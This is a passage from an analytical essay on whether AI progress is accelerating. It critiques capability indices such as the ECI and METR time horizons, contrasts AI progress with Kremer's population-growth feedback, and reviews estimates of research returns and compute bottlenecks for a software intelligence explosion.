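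To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of capability has this property. The spacing of the ECI's units comes from the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI chose to link capability to scores. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-shaped formula. Lewis considers this choice of formula fairly minor, because it changes the gaps between neighbouring models more than the overall picture.

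Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719, so on that scale a single update added more capability than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from how long the people METR timed took to do the tasks. If the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in ability will look like exponential growth in time horizons.

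Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure because people care about it directly. But that doesn't make a trend in money safe to extrapolate. One commenter on the post pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of world output in about three years.

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by choosing a scale in advance and predicting the next score on it. For GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the broken line fitted to the December 2025 records predicted 161, and the straight line predicted 155. The actual score was 162. Because 161 lies between 155 and 162, the broken line's prediction was closer on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

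The November result is harder to judge. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, while the broken line had predicted 169 and the hyperbola 178, so the hyperbola was closer by a point. But if we convert these scores into time horizons that double every five points, the broken line is closer, because its prediction is 50% too low and the hyperbola's is 74% too high. A fixed scale can show that a forecast was wrong, but when two forecasts miss in opposite directions, which one is closer can depend on the choice of scale.

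A forecaster could also predict the ECI correctly without knowing what a higher score would mean for the world. Lewis finds it "a bit too convenient" to extend a trend in its own terms and postpone that question.

### Causes and outcomes

In Kremer's model, population is both a cause and a result of growth, whereas a benchmark score is only a result. AI progress would continue at the same pace if Epoch AI stopped publishing the ECI.

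Computing power causes AI progress, but chips don't reproduce as people do. Companies have to buy them, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this spending depends largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue.

Higher scores can accompany real feedback only if the skills they measure help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. AI could become extremely good at tuning its own training code while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. A broad index would then understate the feedback, while an index made mostly of coding tests would overstate the feedback's effect on the economy.

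Kremer could also test cause and effect by comparing regions, such as Tasmania, that rising seas had separated. AI research has no comparably isolated groups. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that OpenAI's work often draws on academic research, and that language models use a technique inspired by work on image recognition. If one company improves faster than another, its own research effort may explain only part of the difference.

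### Fifty benchmarks and two hundred models

The population series cover thousands of years, long enough for many wars and plagues to average out. The AI series cover a few years and consist mostly of record scores from a few companies. According to Lewis, the ECI draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. By comparison, a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people.

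The tests used to measure AI also change as models improve, whereas population series count people throughout. Test designers aim for questions that current models can partly pass, and they replace tests that have become too easy.

Lewis argues that this might explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are trained for. On average, these benchmarks have slopes in the ECI formula about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so they separate models more sharply. The index may have come to give more weight to the strengths of the newest models.

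METR's measure may have a similar flaw, because it joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. Progress seems to speed up at about the point where the best models moved from one set to the other. If both measures have this problem, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it appears to be. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, is a single test with a relatively shallow slope.

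Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so it may have handled the new tests correctly. The objection also applies more to the size of the break than to the trend since, which has predicted later scores on the same index reasonably well.

AI researchers do have one large advantage over historians, who can't go back and count the population of ancient Rome. Anyone who still has an old model can run it on a new test. Lewis notes that AI models don't get tired and can be reset, so the data could in principle become much better than any data on human ability.

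### How the population feedback ended

World population left its hyperbolic trend because richer people were having fewer children, not because food ran out. Output was still growing quickly in the 1960s, but the extra output raised incomes instead of producing more people. A forecaster who watched only for shortages would have missed the change.

For AI, the equivalent would be a change in what people do with the gains. A company that doubles its software's efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, serve twice as many customers, or spend less on chips. Companies are now putting much more into research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase in research could reverse if customers would pay more for the computing power than the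 company thought the research was worth.

Voters and governments can also break the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. A decision to slow AI development for safety would be the closest parallel to smaller families, because in both cases people choose less growth than their resources allow.

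The feedback could also lose its effect without anyone choosing to stop it. Suppose training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and the gains would stop until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". This would be more like running out of a resource than like the fall in birth rates.

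A rising capability index would be consistent with either kind of ending. World population stayed above von Foerster's curve long after it had begun to grow more slowly than the curve.

### Money that buys researchers

The best argument for comparing AI with population is that AI could restore the feedback that population growth once provided. Alexander (2019), in *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled*, argues that growth stopped accelerating because societies lost their reliable way of turning wealth into researchers. Machines could replace farm workers, but they couldn't invent anything. If AI can do research, money can buy researchers again, and their discoveries make more money to buy more of them. Davidson's 2021 work on explosive growth makes a similar case.

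An AI workforce could also grow much faster than a human population, which needs about a generation to double. A company can double its AI workforce by doubling its number of chips or making its software twice as efficient. Because more efficient software needs no new factories or power stations, much of the recent debate is about whether software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration.

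### When research pays for more research

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given chip can do, and let R be total research effort. Most studies start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = cR^λA^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. R is then proportional to A, which gives

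(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(λ−β)

This is the general hyperbola from the first section, with δ = λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. Doubling past effort requires as much new research as everyone has done so far, so the AI workforce must double each time to keep the pace constant. If there is no duplicated work and r is 1.2, each doubling of effort makes the workforce 2.3 times as large, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings take less than eight years in total. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

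Analysts can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that each year AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms gives an r of 1.07. The paper compares this figure with other estimates, including one by Davidson and Houlden for image recognition and one by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs.

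| Source | Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but four of the five ranges include 1. The exception is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, which uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. When they used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers instead, the growth rates implied an r of about 0.96.

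The estimates of r could be too low or too high. Ho and Whitfill note that company data leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale, so r would probably be lower if the number of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running models.

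*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mainly uses running costs and adds a second condition, that AI must keep taking over tasks that only people can currently do, or those tasks will eventually delay all the others. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, the paper estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, the second condition is easier to meet than the one for efficiency, although the estimate depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research.

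Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, though according to the paper this share is not a probability. The result depended most on how fast efficiency grew. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

These conditions also avoid much of the problem with capability scales. Efficiency has a natural unit, the computing power needed to do a given job. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their version, but its scale cancels out. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 ECI points. If Epoch AI multiplied all its scores by ten, the same doubling would add 45 points, but each point would correspond to about a tenth as much extra research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises research productivity by 9%, so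 doubling efficiency raises research effort about 1.5-fold, less than the twofold increase needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software-only acceleration is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending. In the standard formula they use, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips therefore raises research output by only 26%. The threshold for r rises from 1 to 3, above every central estimate in the table. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55. That puts the threshold at about 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is just above it.

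Under other formulas, research speeds up until it reaches a maximum rate. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through an example in which even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would rule out a singularity, but a month's progress would still take only a day.

The evidence on how far researchers can make up for a lack of chips is thin. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour was a good substitute for computing power. But they warn that chips could still limit progress if researchers have to run experiments at the scale of the largest models. The later paper by Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and others calls the findings inconclusive.

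How past discoveries were made is also disputed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argues that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. A reply to it points out that researchers found the transformer and two other major advances in experiments about ten million times smaller than today's largest training runs. The two claims are compatible, because an idea can work in a small test and still bring most of its benefit at large scale. For an AI workforce with limited chips, the question is whether small tests can reliably identify such ideas.

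Alexander's argument allows the number of chips to grow, because money can buy chips too. Buying more would ease the bottleneck, but the speed of the feedback would then depend on investors, factories and power supplies.

The history of population can't settle whether AI progress will accelerate, because the same returns to research (r) can have opposite effects in the two cases. In Kremer's model, with land's share of output at one third, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people, so population growth accelerates if r is above one third. Doubling the efficiency of AI software only doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so AI progress accelerates only if r is above 1, or above 3 if experiments matter as much as Ho and Whitfill estimate. An r of 0.8 would make population growth speed up and AI progress slow down.

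Even if ten thousand years of population data fit a hyperbola perfectly, the fit would therefore not help us estimate r for AI software. The case for feedback depends on measuring r inside AI companies and how much of the research AI can do. METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up is an early attempt at the second measurement.
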